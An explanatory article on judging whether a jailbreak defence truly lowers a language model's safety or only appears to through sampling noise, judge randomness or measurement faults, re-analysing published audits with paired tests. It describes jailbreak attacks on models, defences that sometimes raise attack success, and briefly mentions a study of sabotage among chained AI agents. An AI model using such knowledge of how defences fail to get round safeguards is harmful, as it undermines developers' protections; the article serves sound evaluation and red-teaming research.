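# Safety regressions after adding a jailbreak defence: telling sampling noise from a real side effect

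## What a safety regression under a defence is

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak defence is anything added to the model to stop these prompts from working, such as an input filter, extra instructions or further training. To test a defence, people run a fixed set of attack prompts with and without it and count the harmful answers. The count usually falls with the defence on, but sometimes it rises a little, and someone has to decide whether the defence has made the model less safe. A safety regression is a fall in measured safety after a change. The word "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means something that a new version breaks, and is unrelated to statistical regression.

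Suppose a model answers safely on 98 of 100 attack prompts with no defence, and on 95 of the same 100 with a defence. The observed failure rate has more than doubled, from 2% to 5%, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.44. This means that if the defence made no difference and the seven failures fell at random between the two groups of 100 answers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. The defended model would need ten failures, against the same two, for p to drop below 0.05.

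That result doesn't show that the defence is harmless either. The exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.2% to 7.0% without the defence and 1.6% to 11.3% with it. These data are consistent with a real doubling of the failure rate, and also with a small decrease.

There are three possible explanations for the extra failures. The first is chance. Models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The 100 prompts are also a small selection from all the attacks someone might have written. The second is a measurement fault, where the model is as safe as before but something in the counting differs between the two runs. For example, the defence might change the style of the answers and the grader might misread the new style. The third is a real effect, where the defence makes the model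 comply more often, perhaps by rewording a request into a form the model never learned to refuse. Any mixture of the three could produce the same five failures.

### Scores, judges and arms

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer, according to a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and the model's response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases or, most often now, another language model. The safety score is 100% minus the ASR. An arm is one condition of the experiment, so the example above has an undefended arm with an ASR of 2% and a defended arm with an ASR of 5%.

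Some benchmarks give the safety score another name, such as the "non-violating response rate" in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's headline figure, the "Resilience Gap", is the difference between that rate on plain harmful prompts and on the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. This compares types of prompt rather than defended and undefended systems, but the results can be similarly hard to explain. Three of the eight systems tested produced fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list real robustness, quirks of the evaluator or of text generation, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak as possible reasons, without choosing between them.

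Chouldechova and colleagues make a distinction that helps here. An observed ASR is an estimate. What people want to know is the probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds, where success means meeting the intended standard of harm and not merely the judge's approximation to it. The change between two arms then breaks up roughly like this:

```
observed change in ASR =   change in the true success probability
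                         + change in the measurement error
                         + sampling noise
```

The three explanations correspond to the three terms. A judge that inflates the ASR by three points in both arms adds nothing to the difference, but one that does so only in the defended arm produces the whole regression in the example. Using more prompts shrinks the last term but not the middle one, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about systematic mismeasurement than about sampling variation.

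Sampling variation is still a large concern at the sample sizes people use. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. JBB-Behaviors has 100, StrongREJECT 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520. Researchers often run only part of a dataset, and Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. In their example, if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. Dataset sizes have not changed much since. Maple and colleagues use 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, so one answer to a plain prompt changes the result for its hazard by about four percentage points.

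Beyer and colleagues also give two reasons for using small sets: attacks take a lot of compute to run, and a small set is enough when the effect is large. That seems right for showing that an attack breaks a model nearly every time, but it doesn't apply to a drop of three points.

### What a defence can touch

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts jailbreak defences by stage: training, guarding the input, modifying the input, intervening during generation, refining the output and guarding the output. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, separates defences that detect an attack from those that alter the input, the model or the output. This second distinction is the one that matters for a regression, because it limits the possible explanations.

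A block-only defence can stop a prompt or an answer but never changes what the model sees or writes. Examples include perplexity filters and guard models such as Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts and answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a reference language model finds a text, and machine-made attack strings tend to score very high. Applied to a fixed set of answers, a block-only defence turns some harmful answers into refusals and may do the same to some harmless ones, but it never turns a refusal into a harmful answer. It therefore can't raise the true ASR on single exchanges. The argument is weaker for longer conversations, because a blocked turn changes what comes next. If the measured ASR on single exchanges still goes up, either the model produced different answers the second time or the counting changed.

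Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report such rises in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They ran eleven defences on six open models and measured how often each model complied with the unsafe questions in XSTest, a test set that also includes safe questions that sound dangerous. With Llama Guard checking the output, DeepSeek-V2-Lite complied with 20.1% of the unsafe questions, up from 18.1% with no defence, and Gemma 2 complied with 13.0%, up from 11.1%. If the guard only passed or withheld finished answers, as its design implies, something else caused these rises of about two points.

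Defences that rewrite or perturb the input have no such limit. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) traces these defences to the observation that small surface changes can stop a jailbreak prompt from working. They paraphrase the prompt, split it into unusual tokens or insert random characters, and the model responds to the altered text. It may then refuse a prompt it would otherwise have answered, or answer one it would otherwise have refused.

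Added instructions also change the model's input, though they leave the user's words alone. The standard case is a system prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, and worked examples of refusals are another. Further training changes the weights, so it can change the response to any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the attacks the developer had in mind. Two of the stages in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* fall between these groups. One steers the model while it generates, which can affect about as wide a range of responses as changing its weights. The other uses a second model to revise the answer instead of withholding it, which produces new text, so it isn't block-only either.

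### Refusing too much and losing skill are different outcomes

The "side effects" of a defence mostly refer to over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) and lost capability (worse performance on ordinary tasks), rather than a regression in the safety score. Zhang and colleagues measure both side effects, along with the extra cost of running the defence. In their results, a defence called Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, cut Mistral 7B's acceptance of unsafe questions from 28% to 1% but raised its full refusals of the safe XSTest questions from 0.4% to 80.8%. PriorityGoal, which adds an instruction to rank safety above helpfulness, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 81% to 8%.

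A safety regression is different from both of these, and odder, because the defence seems to make the system less safe. Over-refusal often goes with a better safety score, since, as Maple and colleagues remark, a system that does nothing is vacuously safe. Beyer and colleagues therefore want safety and over-refusal reported together.

### An audit in which 11 of 30 results got worse

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, report many regressions of this kind. They tested six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a single workstation, using the default settings of Ollama, a program for running models locally. They used 100 single-turn attack prompts, some they wrote themselves and the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic datasets. All are what they call semantic jailbreaks, fluent text that works through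 role-play, an invented persona or a hypothetical scenario.

Developers built most of the defences in the audit against a different attack, which uses strings of odd characters that a computer search has tuned to break the model. Pratap and colleagues expected the defences to fail on fluent text, and they wrote down how each would fail before they inspected the data. For SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing, they predicted an ASR at least as high as the undefended model's.

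Five defences were tested on the single-turn prompts. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly swaps 10% of the characters in each, runs the model on all ten and follows the majority. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), asks the same model to fill the gaps, and votes over seven versions made this way. Semantic Smoothing also votes over seven versions, which it makes by paraphrasing, summarising or rewording the prompt in other ways. Erase-and-Check deletes stretches from the end of the prompt, runs a safety filter on what remains, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any shortened version. The perplexity filter rejects text that looks statistically unusual. The last two are block-only by design, and the other three alter the input. None of the five adds instructions or changes the model's weights.

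The judge, Llama-Guard-3 (8 billion parameters), used a yes-or-no rubric to label whether each answer meaningfully complied with the attacker's aim. Three people checked a subset of its labels. The table below gives the ASRs in per cent, with values above the same model's undefended ASR in bold.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
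| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 | **5** |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | **4** | **11** | 0 | **1.5** | **1.2** |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | **38** | 20 | **36** | **32** | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | **62.5** | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

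The cells are based on different numbers of answers. The undefended arm has one answer to each of 100 prompts, and Semantic Smoothing has 200 conversations per model. The perplexity column seems to pool five threshold settings, for 500 records per model, which would explain how DeepSeek-R1 can score 1.2% (6 of 500). Pratap and colleagues also tested a sixth defence, a monitor that watches a conversation as it develops, but only on multi-turn attacks. They ran no undefended arm for those attacks, so the monitor's mean ASR of 42.1% has no baseline.

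Their first claim is that 11 of the 30 defended cells lie above the model's own baseline, and that defences therefore sometimes make models less safe. The count is correct. They call marking these cells descriptive and do not adjust for having looked at 30. But they also describe the increases on the four resistant models as "entirely defense-induced", because those models refused every attack when undefended. A single undefended run can't establish that causal claim, because a model with a true ASR of 1% would refuse all 100 prompts in more than a third of such runs.

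Of the other 19 cells in the table, six are below baseline and thirteen are ties at 0%. Four of the six models started at zero, so in 20 of the 30 cells the ASR could not fall. Seven of the eleven increases are in those 20. In the other ten cells (Phi-4 and Granite), where the ASR could move either way, it rose four times and fell six. Five of the eleven increases, including DeepSeek-R1's jump from 0% to 11%, came under Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, the two defences that, as published, can't make a model comply more often. For those five, at least, a real effect looks like the least likely of the three explanations.

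Similar increases appear in Zhang and colleagues' table for unsafe questions, where 22 of 65 defended cells are worse than the undefended model, about the same share as in this audit. That share alone isn't enough to determine whether defences often do harm or tables of this sort are noisy.

The average effect of a defence is easily confused with an interaction. The average effect is the change in ASR that the defence causes, averaged over the conditions tested, here the six models in the table. The observed averages are all small, between 2.67 points down (Self-Denoised Smoothing) and 2.67 points up (Semantic Smoothing). An interaction is present when the effect of a defence differs with the model, the attack or another defence in place. Self-Denoised Smoothing is the clearest candidate for one. Under it, Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001), Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36% (p ≈ 0.064),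 and the other four stayed at zero. Its average fall of 2.67 points is accurate but does not describe any of the six models. Saying that a defence causes a regression on only one model is a claim about an interaction, and a significant result on that model is not enough to establish it.

Phi-4's ASR rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, the largest increase among the 30 cells. Pratap and colleagues' second claim is that the defence caused this increase. They suggest that its random characters preserve the attack's meaning but disrupt the surface text that Phi-4's refusals depend on. Their evidence is a chi-squared test on the two totals (χ² = 4.58, p ≈ 0.03). The test treats the arms as independent groups of 100 prompts, but both arms used the same prompts. A paired test could give stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many individual verdicts flipped. The p-value also comes from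 the largest increase in 30 comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a comparison chosen beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, and all six of their models accepted slightly fewer unsafe questions with it than without it. Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller and older relative of Phi-4, accepted 28.1% with it and 31.5% without it. These were plain unsafe questions rather than jailbreaks, so this result doesn't contradict the Phi-4 result, but it makes it hard to claim that SmoothLLM weakens the Phi family in general. SmoothLLM may have weakened Phi-4 on these 100 prompts, or the undefended run may have had unusually few failures by chance.

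## Where run-to-run variation comes from and how large it is

Whether Phi-4's undefended run was lucky depends on how much its score varies between identical runs. A null run measures this directly by repeating the same arm with the same prompts, settings and judge, then comparing the two results as if one of them had a defence. Any difference between them is noise. Pratap and colleagues report one undefended run per model, so the noise in their table has to be estimated from other people's repeats.

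A null run captures randomness in the model's answers, the hardware and the judge. On a hosted model, it can also capture changes the provider made between the two runs. It can't show how much the results would vary with a different set of prompts, since both runs use the same set.

### The choice of prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger imaginary pool. The error bar describes how much the score would change if different questions were drawn. Random sampling is a generous assumption for jailbreak prompts, which people collect from forums and papers or write themselves. The error bar accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for differences between the pool and the attacks a deployed model will face.

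Prompts that resemble each other tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the one from the usual formula, which assumes independent questions. A hundred jailbreak prompts built from ten role-play templates would have the same problem.

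The choice of prompts also affects how much the score changes on a rerun. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. He called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A test set with many borderline requests will give noisier totals than one full of requests that the model always refuses.

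### Random sampling of answers

Temperature controls how a model picks each token from its weighted list of candidates. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). A one-token difference early in the response can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Larsen used five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests that got more than one label across the five seeds.

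| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These percentages are higher than the flip rate between two runs of an ordinary jailbreak evaluation, for two reasons. First, five runs have more chances to disagree than two. Larsen reports the average share of the five labels that matched the most common one, which implies that any two runs disagreed on roughly 2 to 7% of requests at temperature 0 and 5 to 15% at temperature 1. Second, Larsen used a third label, partial compliance, in addition to refusal and compliance. When he pooled all 20 answers per request, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, compared with 11.4% when he counted partial compliance as refusal and 17.8% when he counted it as compliance.

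Jailbreak prompts could well be less stable than these plain requests. Within each model Larsen tested, the requests that drew more compliance also had less consistent labels, and jailbreaks are meant to increase compliance. Larsen didn't test jailbreaks, so this is a guess.

Sampling also means that an ASR of zero from one answer per prompt is weak evidence that the model always refuses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. A Qwen3 judge counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it counted at least one success for half of the requests. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 0.7% chance per attempt is enough to reach 50% over 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues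 point out that picking from many answers can also magnify a judge's false positives, so some of these successes may not be real.

They sampled at temperature 0.8, Ollama's documented default. Pratap and colleagues ran their audit on Ollama's default settings, so the answers they collected probably contain this kind of sampling noise.

The rate of "at least one success in K attempts" rises with K even if the model stays the same, while the average success rate over K attempts only becomes more precise. A comparison between two arms needs the same rule and the same K in both.

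### Nondeterminism at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same request, although in theory it should give the same one every time. In Larsen's runs at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on which other prompts it is processing at the same time. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

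*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for the variation between its own repeat runs. The study tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, with greedy decoding throughout. Some requests were in plain text, and others were disguised, for example by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. When the same condition was run again, only 12 to 58% of answers came back identical. Most of the changes in wording did not affect the verdict on whether the model had refused, which changed for only 1.0 to 4.3% of answers.

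Miller advises against running evaluations at temperature 0 just to reduce variance, because it changes the behaviour under test. In an idealised case where the answer is a single token, a model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time at temperature 1 would never give it at temperature 0. The score would be more repeatable, but it would no longer describe the model that people use at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single label matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. He recommends low temperatures for deployment where safety matters. If a deployed model does run at temperature 0, testing it at that temperature is right.

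### A fresh run of the attack search

Some jailbreak attacks are fixed texts, like the 100 single-turn prompts in the audit. Others are programs that search for a prompt that works. These make random choices, so running the search again produces different prompts and a different ASR. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran several such attacks with five random seeds each. For most set-ups, the ASR differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds. They used only ten prompts, so 20 points is two prompts, and the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a bigger test.

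*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured run-to-run variation, including the variation that comes from the attacker. In its tool, SimpleAudit, one model acts as the attacker by playing the user and writing the questions, a second model answers, and a third grades the conversation. The study ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times and gave each run a safety score from 0 to 100, based on the severity of the failures. For models with their safety training intact, a single run was on average 8.3 points from the mean of all ten, and the mean of nine runs was 0.9 points from it.

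The 0.9-point figure for nine runs follows almost automatically from the 8.3-point figure for one, because leaving one run out of ten moves the mean by a ninth of that run's distance from it. If runs scatter roughly in a bell curve, the mean of nine fresh runs would typically be about 3 points from the long-run average, rather than 0.9. The single-run figure is still a useful warning about small tests, although a severity score on eight scenarios isn't directly comparable to an ASR on 100 prompts.

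### Inconsistent judges

A language-model judge can label the same answer differently from one run to the next. Larsen checked this on prompts where all five greedy answers were identical, so any change in label had to come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So a judge can be less consistent on one model's answers than on another's, and a low rate of mixed labels in one arm doesn't guarantee a low rate in the other.

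Monteuuis and colleagues found a much larger effect with a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge rates it harmful ten times in a row. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges, including the 8-billion-parameter version that Pratap and colleagues used. The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. It made no difference when the judge ran at temperature 0, so the judge's randomness caused the whole fall.

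They conclude that a single verdict overstates the ASR. That seems too strong for a comparison of averages. An answer that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only about 35% of the time, so requiring all ten measures how consistently an attack succeeds rather than its average success rate. A single verdict is a noisy estimate of the judge's average verdict, and the noise averages out over many prompts. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a judge's bias, however.

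### Changes in hosted models between days

The provider of a hosted model can change it at any time, so two arms run on different days may not have used quite the same model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their large set of guardrail tests included 18 conditions that they happened to have run on more than one day with the same settings, using 100 prompts and greedy decoding. The ASR differed between days by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 6.

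These repeats can't separate a change in the model from the ordinary nondeterminism of greedy decoding. The median difference of two points is about what one would expect from nondeterminism alone, so any evidence of drift is in the few larger differences. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also describe how easily mismatched runs can be mistaken for drift. Their first attempt at matching runs gave differences of 43, 44 and 51 points, all because the conditions differed. In some cases the recorded defence settings were identical, but one run had an additional system message that the software stored elsewhere.

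They then deliberately repeated one experiment on two open models that they hosted themselves. They measured the gap in ASR between two ways of testing the same defence. Across 12 such gaps, the median change from the first experiment to the second was 3 points, and one gap fell from 23 points to 10. This is probably the closest published analogue to repeating a comparison of a defended and an undefended arm, since both measure a difference between two ASRs and include the noise in each.

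### The variance of a difference

Suppose both arms use the same n prompts, and the model answers each prompt K times in each arm. Miller gives a formula for the variance of the difference between the two average scores:

```
                         V + (N_A + N_B) / K
variance of difference = -------------------
                                  n
```

The square root of this is the standard error, and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true difference.

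N_A and N_B are the answer noise in arms A and B. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a prompt that succeeds half the time, about 0.01 for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and zero for one that always or never succeeds. N_A and N_B are the averages of this variance over the prompts in each arm. If the judge gives a fresh verdict on every answer, these terms also include the judge's randomness.

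V is the variance across prompts of the true change, which is the difference between a prompt's success probability with the defence and without it. Measuring that difference exactly would take endless repeats. V is zero if the defence changes every prompt's probability by the same amount, or not at all. If a defence makes ten of 100 prompts go from never succeeding to always succeeding, and another ten do the reverse, the average change is zero but V is 0.2. The standard error of the average change on a new set of 100 such prompts would then be about 4.5 percentage points, even with no answer noise.

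Raising K shrinks only the answer noise. Raising n shrinks everything, but new prompts are harder to get than new answers. In Miller's worked example, a test has 198 questions and the aim is to detect a true difference 80% of the time. With one answer per question the difference has to be at least 13.2 points, and with ten answers 7.5 points. An unlimited number of answers would only lower this to 6.6, because V remains. (Miller's value for V in this example, 1/9, fits a correlation of one third between the two models' scores, whereas he states one half. With one half, the figures would be 12.9 and 6.8.)

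Treating K answers to the same prompt as K separate prompts wrongly divides V by K as well, which makes the result look more precise than it is. For instance, the perplexity filter's column in the audit has 500 records per model but only 100 distinct prompts.

The formula doesn't account for drift. A change in a hosted model can shift the results for many prompts in the same direction. If one arm ran before the change and the other after it, using more prompts or collecting more answers won't average out the shift.

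Whether V belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the claim is that a defence raised the ASR on these 100 prompts, only prediction noise matters, so V drops out and enough answers per prompt can make the standard error arbitrarily small. If the claim is that the defence makes the model weaker against attacks of this kind, V stays in because the 100 prompts are a sample of those attacks.

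Wang illustrates the difference with two models that get 50 and 52 right on the same 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the second isn't reliably better, because a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

Variation between answers to the same question often matters more than the choice of questions. Wang compared many pairs of models on mathematics, coding and other tests, and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise when both models answered the same questions. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise. A model with a defence and the same model without it are also closely related, so sampling more answers per prompt may be an easy way to get a clearer result. This is less certain for a defence that rewrites the prompt, because it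 could help on some prompts and hurt on others, which would make V large.

### Why many flips can leave the total almost unchanged

In a null run, a flip from safe to harmful is as likely as a flip from harmful to safe, so most flips cancel. With F flips, the net change in the number of harmful answers has a standard deviation of √F. If 16 of 100 prompts flip, the standard deviation is four percentage points, and the ASR changes by at most two points a little more than half the time.

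The formula gives the same result. When nothing has changed, V is zero. With one answer per prompt, the expected share of prompts that flip is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the prompts, which equals N_A + N_B. The standard error is therefore √(flip rate / n).

The repeats in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* fit this well. Flip rates of 1.0 to 4.3% imply a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.1 points at n = 100. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated nine conditions, the refusal rate on harmful requests stayed the same in five, moved by one point in two and moved by two points in the other two. They note that the flips nearly cancel and that this isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The flips cancel about as much as they would if a coin toss decided the direction of each one, so similar cancelling should occur in other evaluations with equally few flips.

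Two evaluations with the same ASR can have very different amounts of noise. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% on every run. If instead each of the 100 prompts succeeds 20% of the time, the average ASR is still 20%, but two runs will differ on about 32 prompts, and the change in ASR between them has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Sampling ten answers per prompt would cut that to 1.8 points. Real test sets are somewhere between these two cases, and nobody can tell where from a single run.

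This is why the number of flips is the most useful result of a null run. The totals of two identical runs may match by chance, which would wrongly suggest that there is no noise. Counting flips is more likely to reveal the noise, and gives an estimate of it from just one repeat. A null run of the defended arm is also worthwhile, because a defence such as SmoothLLM adds random changes of its own, and its vote over ten answers may remove some of the noise or add to it.

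### How large a drop chance produces with 100 prompts

The table below applies this to two identical runs with 100 prompts and one answer each. It assumes prompts flip independently and are equally likely to flip in either direction. The last two columns give the chance that the second run looks at least three or five points less safe than the first.

| Expected flips per 100 prompts | Standard deviation of the change in ASR | Chance of a drop in safety of 3 points or more | Chance of a drop of 5 points or more |
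| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 29% | 16% |

The greedy repeats by Zhang, Xu and colleagues are close to the first two rows of the table. With sampled answers, Larsen's results suggest something between the second and third rows for plain harmful requests, and a set of borderline jailbreaks could reach the fourth. A drop of one to three points is therefore ordinary at n = 100, and with sampled answers a drop of five or six isn't unusual. A drop of ten points or more would happen less than 2% of the time, even with 20 flips. The two-point rises under Llama Guard in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* look like something a rerun could produce without any defence.

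The range is often wider for claims about prompts in general. Wang found that on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is close to that of a single model's score. If this also holds for jailbreaks, the standard error of the difference at n = 100 is about 1.4 points for an ASR of 2%, 4.3 points for 24% and 5 points for 50%. At the two higher rates, an eight-point drop could be due to chance.

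Chance could explain several of the audit's small increases, such as OLMo's rise from 0 to 1% under Erase-and-Check, but not DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0 to 11% under the same defence. If the two arms were equivalent, all eleven flips would go in that direction only about once in 2,000 tries. Because Erase-and-Check can only block, a measurement fault is the more likely explanation. For Phi-4, an undefended ASR of 24% is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 36 flips between identical runs, so the standard deviation from answer noise could be between zero and six points. SmoothLLM's 14-point increase is more than twice the top of that range. Taken alone, this comparison is unlikely to be the result of an unlucky pair of runs, but it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, which makes chance more plausible.

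## Testing the difference on the same prompts

Pratap and colleagues used an unpaired test on Phi-4's totals, which were 24 harmful answers out of 100 without SmoothLLM and 38 with it. A paired test compares the results for each prompt with and without the defence. This usually gives a clearer result because some jailbreaks work much better than others, and pairing cancels out those differences.

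The first step is to sort the prompts into a two-by-two table. The published totals don't determine the four inner counts. This is one of several tables that fit:

| | Harmful with SmoothLLM | Safe with SmoothLLM | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful without it | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Safe without it | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The whole change in ASR comes from the 26 prompts whose results flipped. Twenty went from safe to harmful and six from harmful to safe, for a net increase of 14. The other 74 prompts, 18 that succeeded in both arms and 56 that failed in both, affect how large the change is as a share of the test set but provide no evidence about its direction.

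### McNemar's test

If SmoothLLM had no effect, the two arms would amount to a null run, and each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test works out how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If b prompts flip to harmful and c flip to safe, and b is the larger number:

```
p = 2 × (chance of b or more heads in b + c tosses)
```

The factor of two covers equally uneven splits in the other direction, which would also have counted as a difference. With 20 flips in one direction and 6 in the other, the chance of 20 or more heads in 26 fair coin tosses is 0.0047, so p ≈ 0.009.

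If all F flips go the same way, p = 2/2^F. Five flips give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so getting p below 0.05 takes at least six flips. If one prompt flips the other way, at least eight must flip in the main direction, and if two do, at least ten must.

A net change of five prompts or fewer therefore never gives p below 0.05, however large the test set. In the example where failures rose from 2 out of 100 without a defence to 5 out of 100 with one, p is between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on how many prompts failed both times.

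When one arm has no harmful answers, prompts can only flip in one direction, so the totals are enough for a paired test. For example, DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0 to 4% under SmoothLLM gives p = 0.125.

With many flips, (b − c)²/(b + c) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so the test is easier to do by hand than the exact one. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), a study of sabotage in chains of AI agents, uses the exact test below 25 flips and this approximation otherwise. There is little reason to approximate, because a computer can run the exact test at any size a jailbreak evaluation is likely to reach.

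### A clear case and an empty one

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that chance can't explain. It tests harnesses, which are sets of written policies and code that check an AI agent's actions before they run. An automated search built a separate harness for each of 15 combinations of five models and three settings (file systems, finance and telecoms). Each combination then faced 70 attack tasks with and without its harness, giving 1,050 pairs of runs.

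| | Succeeded with harness | Failed with harness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded without it | 94 | 385 | 479 |
| Failed without it | 11 | 560 | 571 |
| Total | 105 | 945 | 1,050 |

The harnesses blocked 385 attacks that had succeeded without them and let through 11 that had failed without them, which gives p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. This value is too small because the test treats the five models' results as independent, although the models faced the same tasks. If all five models had always changed together, the counts would be about 77 tasks and 2, and p would still be about 10⁻²⁰. Tested separately, 13 of the 15 combinations had a significant reduction in successful attacks. The other two, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only one or two successful attacks without the harness, too few to show a significant reduction.

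The test doesn't show that the harnesses caused the 11 new successes. They make up 1.9% of the 571 attacks that failed without a harness, and a second undefended run might have produced just as many. Li and colleagues also point out that their test doesn't account for the randomness of the search. Another search could have found a better or worse harness for the same model.

F41LUR3-F1R57, a group that studies attacks on AI systems, presents its Report 314 as the first empirical observation of a defence that measurably raises the ASR. With a structured defence prompt, the ASR of Nemotron 9B rose from 20% to 30%. Each arm had ten prompts, so the number of harmful answers rose from two to three.

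If both arms used the same ten prompts, McNemar's test gives p = 1 for every table that fits these totals, because a net change of one means the flips split as evenly as an odd number can. The group calls the result preliminary and a reason to investigate further. A second model's ASR fell from 25% to 10% under the same defence. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can't produce 25%, so the size or scoring of that arm must have differed from the description.

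### What Phi-4's totals allow

Phi-4's result is somewhere between these two. The flip count could be any even number from 14 to 62, and the p-value depends heavily on it.

| Prompts that flipped | To harmful | To safe | Exact p | 95% interval for the change in ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 | 7 to 21 points |
| 26 | 20 | 6 | 0.009 | 4 to 24 points |
| 44 | 29 | 15 | 0.049 | 1 to 27 points |
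| 62 | 38 | 24 | 0.10 | −1 to 29 points |

The intervals use the standard error of a paired difference:

```
standard error = √( F − (b − c)²/n ) / n
```

Here F is the number of flips and n is the number of prompts. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed change. The published percentages fit every row equally well, so we can't tell from them how strong the paired evidence is.

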